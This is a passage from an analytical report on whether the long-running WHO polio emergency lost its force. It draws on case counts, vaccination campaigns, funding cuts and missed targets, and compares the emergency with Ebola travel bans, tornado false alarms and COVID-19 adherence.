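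Other choices could make the estimate too high or too low. The old rate may be too high for Pakistan and Afghanistan, because much of the virus exported in the earlier decade came from Nigeria and India. Using only the five years before 2014 cut the net benefit, with lost working time included, from $215 million to $125 million. But the estimate may understate the benefit because it leaves out the cost of any delay to eradication, which Duintjer Tebbens and Thompson put at more than $1 billion a year.

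On the central figures, the measures would have paid for themselves by preventing about a tenth of the expected outbreak costs. That is a low threshold, though perhaps not a trivial one for airport checks, because the Global Polio Eradication Initiative linked only 15% of the importations between 2004 and 2013 to long-distance travel. If airport checks had stopped all of those and nothing else, and if the outbreaks they prevented were of average cost, the programme would have saved modestly more than it cost. Vaccinating travellers was reasonable insurance at that price, but the model cannot show that it worked.

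### When wild virus got out again

The clean record ended in February 2022, when Malawi reported that wild poliovirus had paralysed a child. Genetic analysis linked the virus to Pakistan's Sindh province. In early 2021, WHO had reported persistent transmission in Sindh's largest city, Karachi, among other places. Mozambique found eight cases in 2022.

This outbreak falls outside the model, which covers only virus exported from cases in 2014 to 2016, but the same arithmetic gives a rough check. WHO's early counts for 2019 and 2020 came to 277 wild cases. At one outbreak per 140 cases, that would mean about two outbreaks in polio-free countries. There was one, if Malawi and Mozambique are counted together. Even if vaccinating travellers had no effect, there would be about a 40% chance of seeing one outbreak or none. The pandemic had also cut travel sharply. The later record is therefore consistent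 with the measures having worked fairly well or having done nothing.

The virus found in Hamburg's sewage in October 2025 is even weaker evidence. Its link to Kandahar suggests it came from Afghanistan rather than Pakistan. No paralysed child was found, so the event would not count as an outbreak in the model, which requires at least one reported case.

The spread of polio from one country to another doesn't prove that the first country's government skipped its checks on travellers. Genetic sequencing can show which other viruses a sample is related to, but not what vaccination papers the person who carried it had. That person might have passed an unstaffed desk, shown a forged certificate, or been vaccinated and carried the virus anyway.

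### Has compliance declined since 2020?

The pandemic interrupted the travel measures. According to WHO, in June 2020, with many borders closed, the committee accepted that governments might be unable to enforce its advice everywhere and asked them to stay ready to resume. In February 2021 the committee found that cooperation across borders "appeared to be inconsistently carried out".

Pakistan still had its rule in 2023, when the health ministry's director-general told Arab News that polio vaccination was mandatory for all international travellers regardless of age. Officials also promised to make the certificates more credible. This suggests that forgery was still a concern nine years after the first fakes, but not how common it was.

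Travellers were not always sure that the polio vaccination rule existed. Pakistan's civil aviation authority said that it had imposed no certificate requirement on passengers, and many people took this to mean that the rule had been dropped. Dawn's *No change to polio vaccine requirement for international travel* reports that the same director-general had to explain that nothing had changed. He also said that passengers had complained to the federal ombudsman about airlines that demanded certificates, which shows that some airlines were still checking. British travel advice from TravelHealthPro is less definite, stating only that long-stay visitors "may" have to show proof of vaccination when they leave Pakistan.

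This evidence is too thin to show whether compliance declined. Nobody seems to have published the share of travellers who left with a genuine dose for any year, and the vaccination counts that Duintjer Tebbens and Thompson collected end in 2016. The most detailed accounts of fake certificates and powerless airport staff date from 2014, when the emergency was new, so the system had these faults from the start and they don't show that compliance later declined through fatigue. If anything, the committee's verdicts point to improvement between 2014 and 2016.

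A country's absence from a meeting does not mean that it refused to report, because WHO chooses which governments to invite. Twelve countries reported to the February 2021 meeting, when 29 were on the infected list. According to WHO, the January 2026 meeting received updates on seven countries, three months after WHO had listed 31 as infected.

The clearest loosening was in the reports WHO asked for. In 2016 it asked exporting countries to report every month how many travellers they had vaccinated and how many they had stopped. By June 2020 it asked only for "a regular report", with no set interval or required figures. WHO may have had sensible reasons, such as sparing overstretched health ministries or dropping figures that nobody trusted, but the change removed the numbers that would have been most useful for detecting a decline in compliance.

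## How did polio and the effort against it fare?

Good figures on vaccinated travellers end in 2016, but health workers have kept counting cases. In Afghanistan and Pakistan they recorded 334 cases of wild polio in 2014, 5 in 2021 and 99 in 2024, according to Wassilak and colleagues. In 2025 they recorded 52, with 21 in Afghanistan and 31 in Pakistan, according to The Sentinel's *World Polio Day 2026* (2026).

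The Emergency Committee heard of 29 wild cases in 2026 when it met on 30 September. By 23 October Afghanistan alone had 42, twice its total for all of 2025, according to Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026). Pakistan announced its twelfth on 4 December, according to Xinhua's *Pakistan reports 12th polio case of 2026* (2026). That makes at least 54, already more than in 2025. Pakistan's share of the two countries' combined cases has fallen from 77% between 2014 and 2024 to 22% in 2026.

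Autumn counts tend to understate the year's total, because more cases occur later and laboratories need time to confirm them. In September 2025, officials knew of 28 cases, but the year ended with 52. Comparing the same date across years is safer. *Wild Poliovirus Transmission Persists in Afghanistan and Pakistan* (Bukhari, 2026) reports 62 cases by late October 2024 and 38 by late October 2025. There were 48 by late October 2026, so 2026 looks worse than 2025 but better than 2024.

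### What the sewage showed

Wassilak and colleagues also counted the districts where laboratories confirmed wild virus in a paralysed child or a sewage sample. They found 74 in 2014, 21 in 2022 and 119 in 2024. By this measure the virus was more widespread in 2024 than in 2014, although it paralysed less than a third as many children.

Part of the increase comes from more sampling. The two countries had 42 sewage sampling sites in 2014 and 190 in 2024, and more sites will find virus in more districts even if the virus hasn't spread. The share of samples that test positive depends less on the number of sites. In Afghanistan it was 1% in 2021, 2% in 2022, 13% in 2023 and 23% in 2024. In Pakistan it was 12%, 3%, 5% and 31% in the same years. The resurgence after 2022 was therefore real, but it is doubtful whether 2024 was worse than 2014.

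Sewage samples also showed the resurgence earlier than case counts did. The share of Afghan samples that tested positive jumped in 2023, when Afghanistan and Pakistan together had only 12 cases. In 2021, the year with five cases, about one in eight Pakistani samples contained wild virus. That year is also too favorable a baseline because the low followed pandemic precautions and wild polio tends to rise and fall in a two-year cycle.

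Nigeria was the biggest success of the period. In 2016 it found four wild cases in the north-eastern state of Borno, where Boko Haram insurgents held so much territory that health workers could barely look for the disease. About 469,000 children under five lived in the insurgent-held areas. Vaccination teams used satellite images to find inhabited compounds and estimate how many children lived there, and managers tracked the teams by phone. Soldiers helped free some settlements and vaccinate children in others. By May 2018 about 104,000 young children remained in insurgent-held areas, and 42% of them had received at least one dose. WHO's African Region was certified free of wild polio in 2020, six years into the emergency.

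### The 2016 vaccine switch and the type 2 peak

Between 2014 and 2024, vaccine-derived virus caused far more paralysis than wild virus. Wassilak and colleagues count 3,733 cases of paralysis from type 2 vaccine-derived virus, nearly four times the 951 wild cases in Afghanistan and Pakistan. All but 69 of the vaccine-derived cases came after 2016.

Over about three weeks in April and May of that year, countries withdrew the type 2 oral vaccine as planned, a step known as the switch. Wild type 2 polio was long gone, so the vaccine mainly protected children against outbreaks that the vaccine itself could start. Officials kept a separate type 2 vaccine to fight any outbreak that remained.

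The plan assumed that few such outbreaks were under way and that immunity was high. But type 2 virus was already circulating undetected in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Nigeria and Somalia, and immunity was low in many communities. Outbreak-response campaigns that missed too many children then gave rise to new strains. Wassilak and colleagues trace 51 of these to campaigns with the older type 2 vaccine and 19 to campaigns with the newer one. Cases peaked at 1,082 in 2020 (WHO's early count, before late results came in, was 1,009). An external evaluation that Wassilak and colleagues cite found the switch well organised but "strategically a failure", mainly because the outbreak response was too slow, too narrow and of poor quality.

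Type 2 cases have since fallen. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Meeting of the Polio Oversight Board (POB)* (2025), the minutes of a September 2025 meeting, records 448 cases in 2024. Bukhari reports that by late October 2025 WHO knew of 151 cases that year in 13 countries, compared with 182 in 16 countries at the same point in 2024. The fall from 182 to 151 is a fairer guide than the fall from 448, because 448 is the total for a full year.

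The decline seems to have continued in Africa. *Africa moves closer to polio-free future as detections fall 33%, WHO says* (Paul, 2026) reports that detections fell by a third in 2026, and *Five African countries end polio outbreaks* (WHO Regional Office for Africa, 2026) reports that five countries there have stopped their outbreaks. By late 2026, then, vaccine-derived polio was declining in Africa while wild polio was rising in Afghanistan.

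### Many campaigns, uneven results

The main method of fighting polio is the mass campaign, in which vaccinators try to give drops to every young child in an area within days. Afghanistan and Pakistan together held 196 of these between 2014 and 2024, about 18 a year, not counting many small ones around individual outbreaks. There is no sign in that number that the two countries had stopped trying.

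To measure a campaign's quality, surveyors afterward sample children in an Afghan district or a Pakistani subdistrict and check the results against a 90% threshold. On average, 25% of the areas they checked in Afghanistan and 20% of those in Pakistan failed. Official tallies were much more favorable, with only 2% to 5% of children recorded as missed.

The true failure rates may be higher than those measured in the surveys. Vaccinators mark a child's fingernail after giving the drops, but in Pakistan some marked children they had not vaccinated. Investigators found the same practice in Nigeria in 2023 and 2024, in areas without security problems. In Afghanistan the surveys relied on local staff, which makes the results less trustworthy.

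Pakistan and Afghanistan often ran their vaccination campaigns at different times. Families move back and forth across the border, so a child can miss both campaigns by being in the other country each time. From 2021 to 2024 Pakistan held 28 campaigns and Afghanistan 30, but they fully synchronised only seven. The two countries plan to vaccinate simultaneously from 12 to 18 December 2026, and Pakistan alone aims to reach more than 45 million children, according to Xinhua's *Pakistan reports 11th polio case of 2026* (2026).

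In Afghanistan the authorities also limited how vaccinators could work. Going door to door reaches more children than asking parents to bring them to a mosque. Bans on door-to-door work spread through many provinces from May 2018. The Taliban, who took Kabul in 2021, gradually relaxed the bans, and by mid-2024 teams could go door to door in at least 96% of districts. In August 2024 the Taliban banned the practice nationwide again. Kandahar city has had no door-to-door campaign since they took power.

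### Slower responses and fewer preventive campaigns

Wassilak and colleagues found that the sooner a country began vaccinating in response to a polio outbreak, the sooner the virus stopped spreading, but that few countries met WHO's timetable. Countries controlled the type 2 outbreaks of 2016 to 2018 better than later ones, except in Nigeria and Somalia. Some countries held their first or second round of vaccination six months to a year after a laboratory had found the virus, which Wassilak and colleagues call "illogical" because the virus may have moved elsewhere by then.

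Shortages of type 2 vaccine explain some of the earlier delays, but supply is no longer a serious problem and the delays have continued. Wassilak and colleagues conclude that keeping the PHEIC in force has not made countries respond faster since the pandemic. They don't publish average response times by year, so it is hard to say how much slower countries have become.

Between 2010 and 2014, countries held preventive campaigns every year to raise immunity before wild virus could arrive from Nigeria. The number of countries holding them has fallen since 2015, and essentially none have done so since 2022. Some decline made sense once Nigeria had eliminated wild virus. But preventive campaigns also protect against type 1 vaccine-derived virus, and the risk of such outbreaks has grown where routine vaccination is very weak. Experts had expected one of these outbreaks, which was large and long,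 in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

Staffing fell as well. WHO's office in Pakistan, which leads campaign planning there, began reducing its international staff in late 2019. Pakistan had also recruited locally trusted women to visit the same households repeatedly. That programme grew until the end of 2018 and seems to have reached more children, but it was expensive and managers later shrank it. In 2025 the eradication campaign cut field staff in every country it supports.

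The effort in 2025 was large but uneven. Liam Donaldson, who chairs the Independent Monitoring Board, told the Polio Oversight Board in December that countries kept receiving money regardless of how well they performed. The minutes, published as the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Meeting of the Polio Oversight Board (POB)* (2025), record better performance in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and continuing problems in Afghanistan, Pakistan and Nigeria.

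### Money

The Initiative budgeted $5.1 billion for its 2022–2026 strategy, according to Wassilak and colleagues. (Health Policy Watch's *Polio Eradication Imperiled by $2.3 Billion Funding Gap* puts the original request at $4.8 billion.) In October 2024 the Initiative extended the strategy to 2029 and raised the total to $6.9 billion. That averages about $860 million a year over eight years, less than the roughly $1 billion a year in the original plan.

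In September 2025 the Oversight Board approved a budget of $786 million for 2026, 29% less than the roughly $1.1 billion for 2025. The board protected campaigns in Afghanistan and Pakistan, but it reduced the money for outbreak response from $438 million to $300 million, cut surveillance and staff, and dropped vaccination rounds scheduled to boost immunity in advance. A donor representative warned that cutting surveillance and outbreak response together could delay detection and make outbreaks costlier to contain. The cuts also make the fall in African detections in 2026 harder to interpret, because laboratories that test fewer samples will find less virus.

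Wealthy governments' cuts to foreign aid caused most of the shortfall. Geo News' *Ending polio still possible, health officials say, as funding cut by 30%* lists Germany and the United Kingdom among the donors that had cut back. American funding for polio had so far held steady, according to Devex's *Global polio coalition braces for 30% budget cut*, but its future was uncertain.

Donors restored some of the funding in December 2025, when they pledged $1.9 billion at an event in Abu Dhabi. About $1.2 billion of that was new. The Initiative had reported a funding gap of $1.7 billion three months earlier, so the new pledges could have reduced it to about $500 million. Bukhari's report from February 2026 gives a gap of $2.2 billion, but it draws on a WHO document with case counts from October 2025, so that document probably left out the Abu Dhabi pledges. Subtracting the new pledges would leave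 a gap of about $1 billion.

The United Kingdom, a major donor, has since decided to end its direct funding of the Initiative, according to *World Polio Day* (Levin, 2026), an article for the British Polio Fellowship, a charity.

### Target dates

The world's governments resolved in 1988 to eradicate polio by 2000. The campaign has been setting new dates ever since. In October 2023, for example, the Oversight Board kept its aim of stopping wild virus in the low season of 2024 but postponed its goal for vaccine-derived virus, as the minutes in the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Meeting of the Polio Oversight Board (POB)* (2024) record. The main targets were these:

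| Target in force | Wild virus | Type 2 vaccine-derived virus | Result for wild virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Eradicate by 2000 | No separate target | Endemic in 20 countries in 2000 |
| May 2014 | Stop by end of 2014, certify by 2018 | No separate target | Still endemic in 2018 |
| January 2023 | Stop by end of 2023 | Stop by end of 2023 | 12 cases in 2023, 99 in 2024 |
| October 2023 | Stop in early 2024, certify in 2026 | Postponed | 99 cases in 2024 |
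| November 2024 | Certify by 2027 | Certify by 2029 | Still spreading in late 2026 |
| September 2025 | Stop within 12 months | Eliminate in phases | 48 cases in 2026 by late October |
| January 2026 | Stop during 2026 | Stop by 2028 | At least 54 cases by 4 December |

The first target gave the campaign twelve years. Targets set since 2023 for stopping wild virus have allowed about a year or less. The campaign has missed all of these except the one for 2026, which it will almost certainly miss. Certification by 2027 also looks unachievable, because the October 2023 plan allowed roughly two years between stopping the virus and certifying that it was gone, and Pakistan was still reporting new cases in December 2026.

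In December 2025, a month before he became chair of the Oversight Board, Mike McGovern of Rotary warned his colleagues that repeated extensions without progress could damage the campaign's credibility.

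## Did the length of the emergency weaken political attention?

McGovern was worried about missed deadlines, but a similar worry could apply to the emergency itself, which WHO has extended far more often than the campaign has moved its targets. The emergency status may have failed to sustain urgency, while governments' attention rose and fell for other reasons. Or there may have been emergency fatigue, in which officials stopped reacting to the status because it had lasted so long, and urgency fell as a result.

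What WHO should have done depends on whether the emergency status caused fatigue or merely failed to sustain urgency. If it merely failed, ending it in 2018 would have changed little about how governments behaved in 2024. If it caused fatigue, governments would have paid more attention in 2024 had WHO ended the emergency earlier and declared a new one when cases rose. The evidence that the status failed to sustain urgency is fairly good, but the evidence that it caused fatigue is thin, and other causes fit the dates and places better.

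### An emergency without urgent responses

Wassilak and colleagues list a loss of urgency, political will and national ownership among the main obstacles to eradication since the acute phase of the pandemic. In their sense, a government has ownership when it supervises the work, supports it with transport and supplies, and holds officials to account. They argue that where ownership is weak, officials overlook corruption and false finger-marking, in which children are marked as vaccinated when they were not. They think poor work caused by low ownership was the campaign's main problem until donors cut funding in 2025.

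They find that the PHEIC has not sped up outbreak responses since the pandemic. They also urge governments and the campaign's partners to "resume an emergency footing", even though polio is already a declared emergency.

The Polio Transition Independent Monitoring Board, which reviews the handover of polio work to national health systems, made the same complaint in *The struggle for progress* (2024). It wrote that the outbreak response system "is not operating as an emergency programme". The Board had asked WHO to start moving vaccine-derived outbreaks to its Health Emergencies Programme in 2024, but WHO gave the request low priority. Polio was under the highest formal alert that existed at the time, yet WHO's emergency specialists were still not in charge of the response.

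Most of the outbreaks are in Africa. The Independent Monitoring Board's *The Glass Mountain* (2025) reports that the campaign's own analysts named a lack of high-level political engagement as one of four barriers common to the region, along with low domestic funding, competing health priorities and weak routine vaccination. The Board concluded that success would take the kind of commitment governments had once shown against wild virus.

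These verdicts are less independent of one another than they look. Liam Donaldson chairs both monitoring panels, and Wassilak and colleagues wrote their review partly to supplement the Independent Monitoring Board's reports. Insiders may also find it easier to blame governments than the campaign's own strategy. But these insiders have watched the responses closely, and late vaccination rounds are easy to verify.

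Responses might have been even slower without the PHEIC, but this can't be tested because no comparable group of countries faced polio without one. If its main purpose was political advocacy, however, as Shakeel and colleagues argue, it has worked poorly since the pandemic.

### Effort grew in the early years

Pakistan's effort against polio grew during the first few years of the emergency, whereas it should have weakened if a long emergency wears out attention. Shakeel and colleagues report that wild cases there fell from 306 in 2014 to eight in 2017. The share of sewage samples with wild virus also fell, from 35% in 2014 to 10% in 2016, so missed diagnoses alone don't explain the drop in cases. Shakeel and colleagues credit a larger national effort, which included 373 permanent vaccination posts at places such as bus stops and railway stations. By the end of 2017, the committee had advised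 extending the emergency more than a dozen times.

Cases then rose again in 2019 and 2020, which could look like fatigue setting in after five years. But the campaign achieved its highest levels of immunity to type 1 virus in 2019, according to the Independent Monitoring Board, which is hard to square with a general loss of effort. (High average immunity can hide districts that vaccinators can't reach, and the virus survives in those.)

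The rise also followed the spread of bans on door-to-door vaccination in Afghanistan from May 2018 and a change of government in Pakistan that August. Wassilak and colleagues describe the next six years in Pakistan as a series of political transitions, with high turnover among the managers of the national polio centre and weaker oversight as a result. Parliament removed the government in April 2022, and two years of instability followed.

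The effect of the pandemic is harder to separate from fatigue, because it arrived when the emergency was almost six years old. Countries postponed their planned campaigns from March to June 2020, and health workers and money moved to COVID-19. Since then, according to Wassilak and colleagues, national authorities have often ranked other health threats above a prompt response to polio. The Independent Monitoring Board counts more than 37 graded health emergencies in Africa in 2024. Such competition for attention would hurt the polio effort however long its own emergency had lasted. But competition and fatigue can look the same to an outsider, since a minister who says that mpox comes first may also be tired of hearing about polio.

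The best evidence for fatigue is that countries controlled the type 2 outbreaks of 2016 to 2018 better than later ones. This decline in outbreak control may have begun before the pandemic, and it outlasted the pandemic. But outbreaks also multiplied after 2018 and type 2 vaccine ran short, and either problem would slow a government's response even if its attention had not weakened.

### Complacency after 2021

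Complacency is easy to mistake for fatigue because both lead people to do less. Fatigued officials have stopped listening to the warning, while complacent ones believe the danger has nearly passed. The evidence for complacency is much more specific than the evidence for fatigue.

After the low of 2021, all 20 of Pakistan's cases in 2022 came from the south of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa province. Wassilak and colleagues report that the programme then lost its focus on the areas where the virus had historically persisted: Karachi, Peshawar and the districts around Quetta. The Independent Monitoring Board says the programme reclassified these areas as non-endemic so that it could concentrate all its efforts on southern Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, a decision the Board calls a mistake. In 2024 the virus re-established itself in all three areas.

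The low counts had led people to overestimate their success. Natalia Molodecky and Roland Sutter, who had earlier reviewed the 2016 vaccine switch, analysed the campaign's data and told the Board that immunity to type 1 virus had dropped below 90% in both countries just as the virus seemed to be disappearing. Immunity to type 2 had dropped below 80%, yet type 2 virus also stopped spreading in both countries. Because immunity was falling, better vaccination can't explain why the viruses receded. The likelier explanation is that lockdowns and travel restrictions kept infected people from carrying the virus between cities. Once people started moving again, the virus returned to a population with less protection than before.

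In 2023 the Board accused the campaign of promoting an "almost there" story that was "close to magical thinking", a phrase quoted in the Daily Excelsior's *Global polio eradication effort struggles with the end game*. But it also reported encouraging progress that year, and it now says that this optimism rested on a false premise. So the low counts misled specialists who had followed the emergency for years, as well as distant politicians.

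This episode is strong evidence against the PHEIC as a way to maintain urgency. The committee's reasoning in 2014 implied that the status would be most useful when few cases remained, but managers still eased off when that happened from 2021 to 2023.

Keeping the emergency in place continuously may have contributed in one way. A PHEIC is either on or off, and this one was on in 2014 and still on when cases reached their low in 2021, so nobody could learn from it that immunity was falling. This lack of information is a different problem from fatigue, but ending the emergency and later declaring a new one would at least have marked a change.

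### One emergency, different countries

The emergency is equally old everywhere. Its age therefore can't explain, on its own, why attention faded in some countries and grew in others.

Nigeria's commitment began to grow in 2012, when the government set up emergency operations centres for polio, two years before WHO declared the PHEIC. It faded after Africa was certified free of wild virus in 2020. Nigerian officials admitted to the Independent Monitoring Board that "a degree of complacency" followed. WHO's African office let hundreds of experienced staff go after certification, which the Board says made things worse. By 2024 Nigeria had 36% of the world's type 2 cases. Certification came at the right time to explain the change and gave people a reason to relax. The PHEIC can't explain it, because it covered type 2 virus both before and after certification. Nigeria's president has since signed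 health agreements that include polio with all 36 state governors, but the Board thinks the programme has not recovered its earlier drive.

By contrast, the response in the Democratic Republic of the Congo improved. In 2022 the country was running broad campaigns against an epidemic of more than 500 cases. By mid-2025 laboratories were no longer finding the virus in its sewage, and the Board was praising its speed. Congolese teams now aim to start a small local vaccination round within 14 days of detecting the virus, using money and vaccine set aside in advance. Faster laboratory methods have cut the wait for results from 30–40 days to seven or eight. The Board warns that conflict may be hiding some infections. Even so, the country was learning to respond faster more than ten years into the emergency, when fatigue would be expected to slow it down.

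In Pakistan, political attention recovered after the 2024 election. The delegation that met the Board in July 2025 included the minister of state for health, the prime minister's representative on polio and the top civil servants of the provinces. The Board found their commitment strong, but it also found that vaccinators missed more than half of the unreached children because of poor campaign work, not because parents refused. The Congolese delegation was much more junior, led by the coordinator of the emergency operations centre, yet it had more progress to report. High-level attention seems to be a poor guide to whether vaccinators reach children.

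The Board also compared each local campaign in Pakistan with the one before it. Over the ten years to May 2025, 44% of campaigns reached a smaller share of children than the previous one, and over the last five years 48% did. If quality had been declining steadily, the figure should be well above half. The comparison relies on Pakistan's own counts of missed children, which are too low, but a constant bias would not hide a trend.

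The fatigue explanation fits Afghanistan worst of all. According to Wassilak and colleagues, Afghan authorities and insurgents have banned door-to-door vaccination, or whole campaigns, at various times since 1996, which was 18 years before the emergency began. The Taliban's leaders also don't seem to have forgotten about polio. The Board describes them as using it as a bargaining tool to obtain money for other health services, and some people at its July 2025 meeting feared that the programme had become an economic lifeline that the authorities have no incentive to end. Afghanistan's health minister did not travel to Geneva for the meeting, although the organisers had made all the arrangements. The reported reason was that any such trip needs approval from the very top, which suggests that his absence was not a failure of attention.

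### Donors and households

The aid cuts of 2025 came too late to explain slow responses between 2021 and 2024. They also went far beyond polio. The United States announced its withdrawal from WHO in January 2025 and closed its aid agency, USAID, in July. It is very unlikely that it made either decision because of how long the polio emergency had lasted.

The Independent Monitoring Board uses the phrase "donor fatigue", but it attributes this partly to the lack of recent victories. India's success and Africa's certification had each given donors something to show for their money. The Board adds that younger politicians in donor countries have no experience of polio and find it abstract, whereas measles has recently caused outbreaks in countries such as Canada. Both problems come from a campaign that has run since 1988 and has mostly succeeded. Donors would probably have been just as tired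 if WHO had never declared a PHEIC. They still pledged new money in December 2025.

Repeated polio campaigns have made families in southern Khyber Pakhtunkhwa less willing to cooperate. Whole communities there boycott the campaigns because vaccinators keep coming back with drops for one disease while the area lacks other health care, electricity or clean water. Wassilak and colleagues consider these boycotts the main obstacle in the area, ahead of insecurity. In Nigeria and Pakistan, vaccinators have had more success in resistant communities by offering "health camps" that treat children for other problems as well.

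The families are tired of the vaccinators' visits rather than the declared emergency, and a different legal status in Geneva would not have changed how often the vaccinators came. Anyone planning a long emergency should still take this fatigue seriously, because the demands of an emergency can wear people out even when its formal status doesn't.

### Governments also defied a new emergency

Poor compliance late in an emergency is evidence of fatigue only if compliance was better at the start. The fake certificates and weak airport checks in Pakistan in 2014 cast doubt on whether this was true for polio. The Ebola emergency, which WHO declared on 8 August 2014, offers a comparison.

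In *Countries' response to WHO's travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak*, Rhymer and Speare (2016) checked whether governments followed WHO's advice against general travel bans. In March and April 2015 they searched government, travel and news websites for the 196 states bound by the IHR, and wrote to embassies where the answer was unclear. Of the 187 states for which they found usable information, 43 (23%) refused entry to foreigners who had recently been in a country with widespread Ebola. Another 15 (8%) imposed other serious restrictions, such as compulsory quarantine or a medical certificate. In total, 31% exceeded or disregarded the advice.

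The emergency was only seven or eight months old at that point, and some governments had acted much sooner. Australia stopped processing visas for citizens of the affected countries in October 2014, less than three months after the declaration. A lack of resources doesn't explain the breaches either, since ten of the 55 high-income countries had entry bans.

The comparison with Ebola shows only that widespread disregard of WHO's advice does not require a long emergency. The governments that broke the Ebola advice overreacted, closing their borders out of fear, whereas governments that neglect polio do too little. The Ebola study therefore gives no baseline for how much neglect to expect in a new emergency. Rhymer and Speare also looked at a single moment, so they can't say whether compliance rose or fell as the Ebola emergency went on.

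Attention matters so much under the International Health Regulations (IHR) because they carry no penalties. WHO has said that, without penalties, peer pressure and public knowledge are the best incentives to comply. Both depend on people paying attention, so if fatigue did set in, it would remove most of the pressure that the system has.

### How to tell the explanations apart

The judgments about lost urgency rest on indirect evidence. The Independent Monitoring Board drew on more than 30 hours of discussion with almost 100 people, and Wassilak and colleagues drew on data about infections and campaigns. Formal statements are also weak evidence of attention. WHO's member states reaffirmed their commitment to eradication at an Executive Board meeting in early 2026, according to EMPHNET's *Vaccines are bringing us closer to the eradication of polio*, but a government can make such a statement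 without acting on it. WHO's growing delays in publishing the committee's reasoning are a more concrete sign. The delays began in 2024, before the aid cuts, and could reflect declining interest at headquarters or a shortage of staff.

On this evidence, fatigue may have made matters somewhat worse, particularly in African countries whose responses stayed slow after the pandemic, but no part of the record needs it as an explanation. Better data could change that, because the rival explanations make different predictions:

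| Explanation | What should happen if it is right | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency fatigue | The same number of cases draws less attention each year, in most countries at once | News stories and online searches per case; speeches on polio at the World Health Assembly |
| Competition from other emergencies | Attention drops when other outbreaks peak and recovers afterwards | The same measures, set against each country's other outbreaks |
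| Complacency | Effort drops after low case counts or certification and recovers after a resurgence | Staffing, budgets and campaign plans in the following year |
| Changes of government | Effort drops in one country around a political transition | Campaign quality before and after each transition |
| Taliban bans | Fewer children get vaccinated wherever a ban applies, whatever attention leaders pay | Vaccination coverage by district and month |
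| Aid cuts | Effort drops from 2025, most of all where foreign money pays for it | Spending by country and source |

News coverage and searches mainly reflect the public's interest, which may differ from a health minister's. Speeches at the World Health Assembly better reflect what governments think, especially if researchers record each speaker's rank and whether they mention the emergency. But the Assembly meets once a year, so there have been only 13 sessions since the declaration.

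The time between a laboratory's confirmation of an outbreak and the first vaccination round would be more useful, because it measures what governments did. WHO's Polio Information System, which all of the campaign's partners can access, holds data on both outbreaks and vaccination campaigns. An analyst could calculate the delay for every outbreak since 2014 and adjust for vaccine shortages, insecurity and the number of other outbreaks under way. If delays still grew as the emergency went on, including in countries that had no recent success to make them complacent, the case for fatigue would be much stronger.

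## Do other long alarms and emergencies lose their force?

The polio emergency overlapped with a pandemic, political upheaval and aid cuts, so the effect of its length can't be separated from theirs. Other cases can help, but long warnings work differently from long legal emergencies. A warning works only if people keep paying attention and choose to act on it. A legal emergency gives a government powers it would otherwise lack, such as freezing bank accounts or searching homes without a judge's permission, and the government can use them even when the public has stopped paying attention.

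### Tornado warnings

About 75% of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, *Cry Wolf Effect?*, 2019). Forecasters have long worried that people will learn to ignore the warnings.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, looked for this effect in deaths and injuries from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. They tested whether tornadoes hurt more people in parts of the United States where false alarms were more common, after allowing for differences between the storms and between the communities they hit. Where the share of warnings that were false alarms was one standard deviation higher, deaths were 12% to 29% higher and injuries were 14% to 32% higher.

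Lim and colleagues found no such effect in four surveys that asked a total of 4,162 people in the southeastern states what they did. Neither the actual share of false alarms in a county nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took shelter. Residents also thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and those who believed false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter, the opposite of a cry-wolf effect.

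The two results are hard to reconcile. People may give survey answers that make them look good, and places with many false alarms may be more dangerous for reasons that Simmons and Sutter's model didn't account for. Other survey work has found that people respond less in counties with more false alarms, even though they can't judge how common false alarms are where they live. It seems more likely that false alarms have a modest effect on people's responses than that they have none.

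In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) tested experimentally whether false alarms make people less likely to follow advice. Volunteers decided each night whether to salt a town's roads before a possible freeze. Salting cost money, but not salting brought a large penalty if the roads froze. Some of the 354 participants got advice from a decision aid, and the experimenters varied how often it was wrong. In the version with nine extra false alarms, 38 of its 56 recommendations to salt were unnecessary, according to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015). Participants followed that version's advice less often, but the effect was moderate. Telling participants the probability of a freeze improved their trust and their decisions.

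This research is about false and repeated alarms, not long ones. A tornado warning usually lasts less than an hour, and people who doubt warnings do so because earlier ones were wrong. The polio alarm has not been wrong, since the virus has kept crossing borders. The findings apply better to an alarm about a danger that nobody sees for years, because a long quiet spell can look like a false alarm.

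### What people kept doing during COVID-19

COVID-19 restrictions are a better test of the effect of length, because people had to keep following them for months. Petherick, Goldszmidt and colleagues (2021), in *A worldwide assessment of changes in adherence to COVID-19 protective behaviours*, used 238,797 survey responses collected in 14 countries between April and November 2020, and mobile-phone data on movement in 124 countries. They adjusted for how strict each government's rules were at the time, so that relaxing the rules would not count as a drop in adherence.

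The survey asked how often people took each precaution, on a five-point scale. The changes below are measured against the first 30 days after a country's first compulsory restriction:

| Precaution | After 150–180 days | After 210–240 days |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding gatherings | −0.68 | −0.54 |
| Avoiding going out | −0.54 | −0.46 |
| Wearing a mask | +0.73 | +0.99 |

People got worse at keeping their distance and better at wearing masks. Like WHO, Petherick and colleagues had expected a steady decline. What they found was a decline in distancing that slowed and then partly reversed, and no decline at all in mask wearing. They think the difference lies in cost. Staying at home gets harder the longer it goes on, whereas a mask is cheap and people get used to it. (Masks were also scarce at first in some countries, which accounts for some of the early rise.)

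Trust in other people also made a large difference to how fast distancing declined, while trust in institutions made little. After about six months, adherence, as measured by trips to shops and places of recreation, had fallen by 15.5 percentage points more in countries where people tend to distrust strangers. Petherick and colleagues suggest that people will keep making the sacrifice of staying at home only if they expect others to do the same.

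### The case against fatigue

None of this proves that people were tired. Petherick and colleagues list several other possible causes, and they could test some of them:

- Money. Distancing costs people income, so poor countries and unemployed people should have given up fastest. They didn't. The decline was steepest in richer countries.
- Changing risk. People may relax when deaths fall. Allowing for the trend in deaths and for online searches about COVID-19 removed much of the late rebound in distancing, but the earlier decline remained.
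- Enforcement. Police may have stopped punishing people who broke the rules. No good data existed across countries, so this explanation stayed open.

The researchers conclude that fatigue may have contributed and that several causes probably worked together. They could not conclude more because they had no repeated measurements of how tired people felt.

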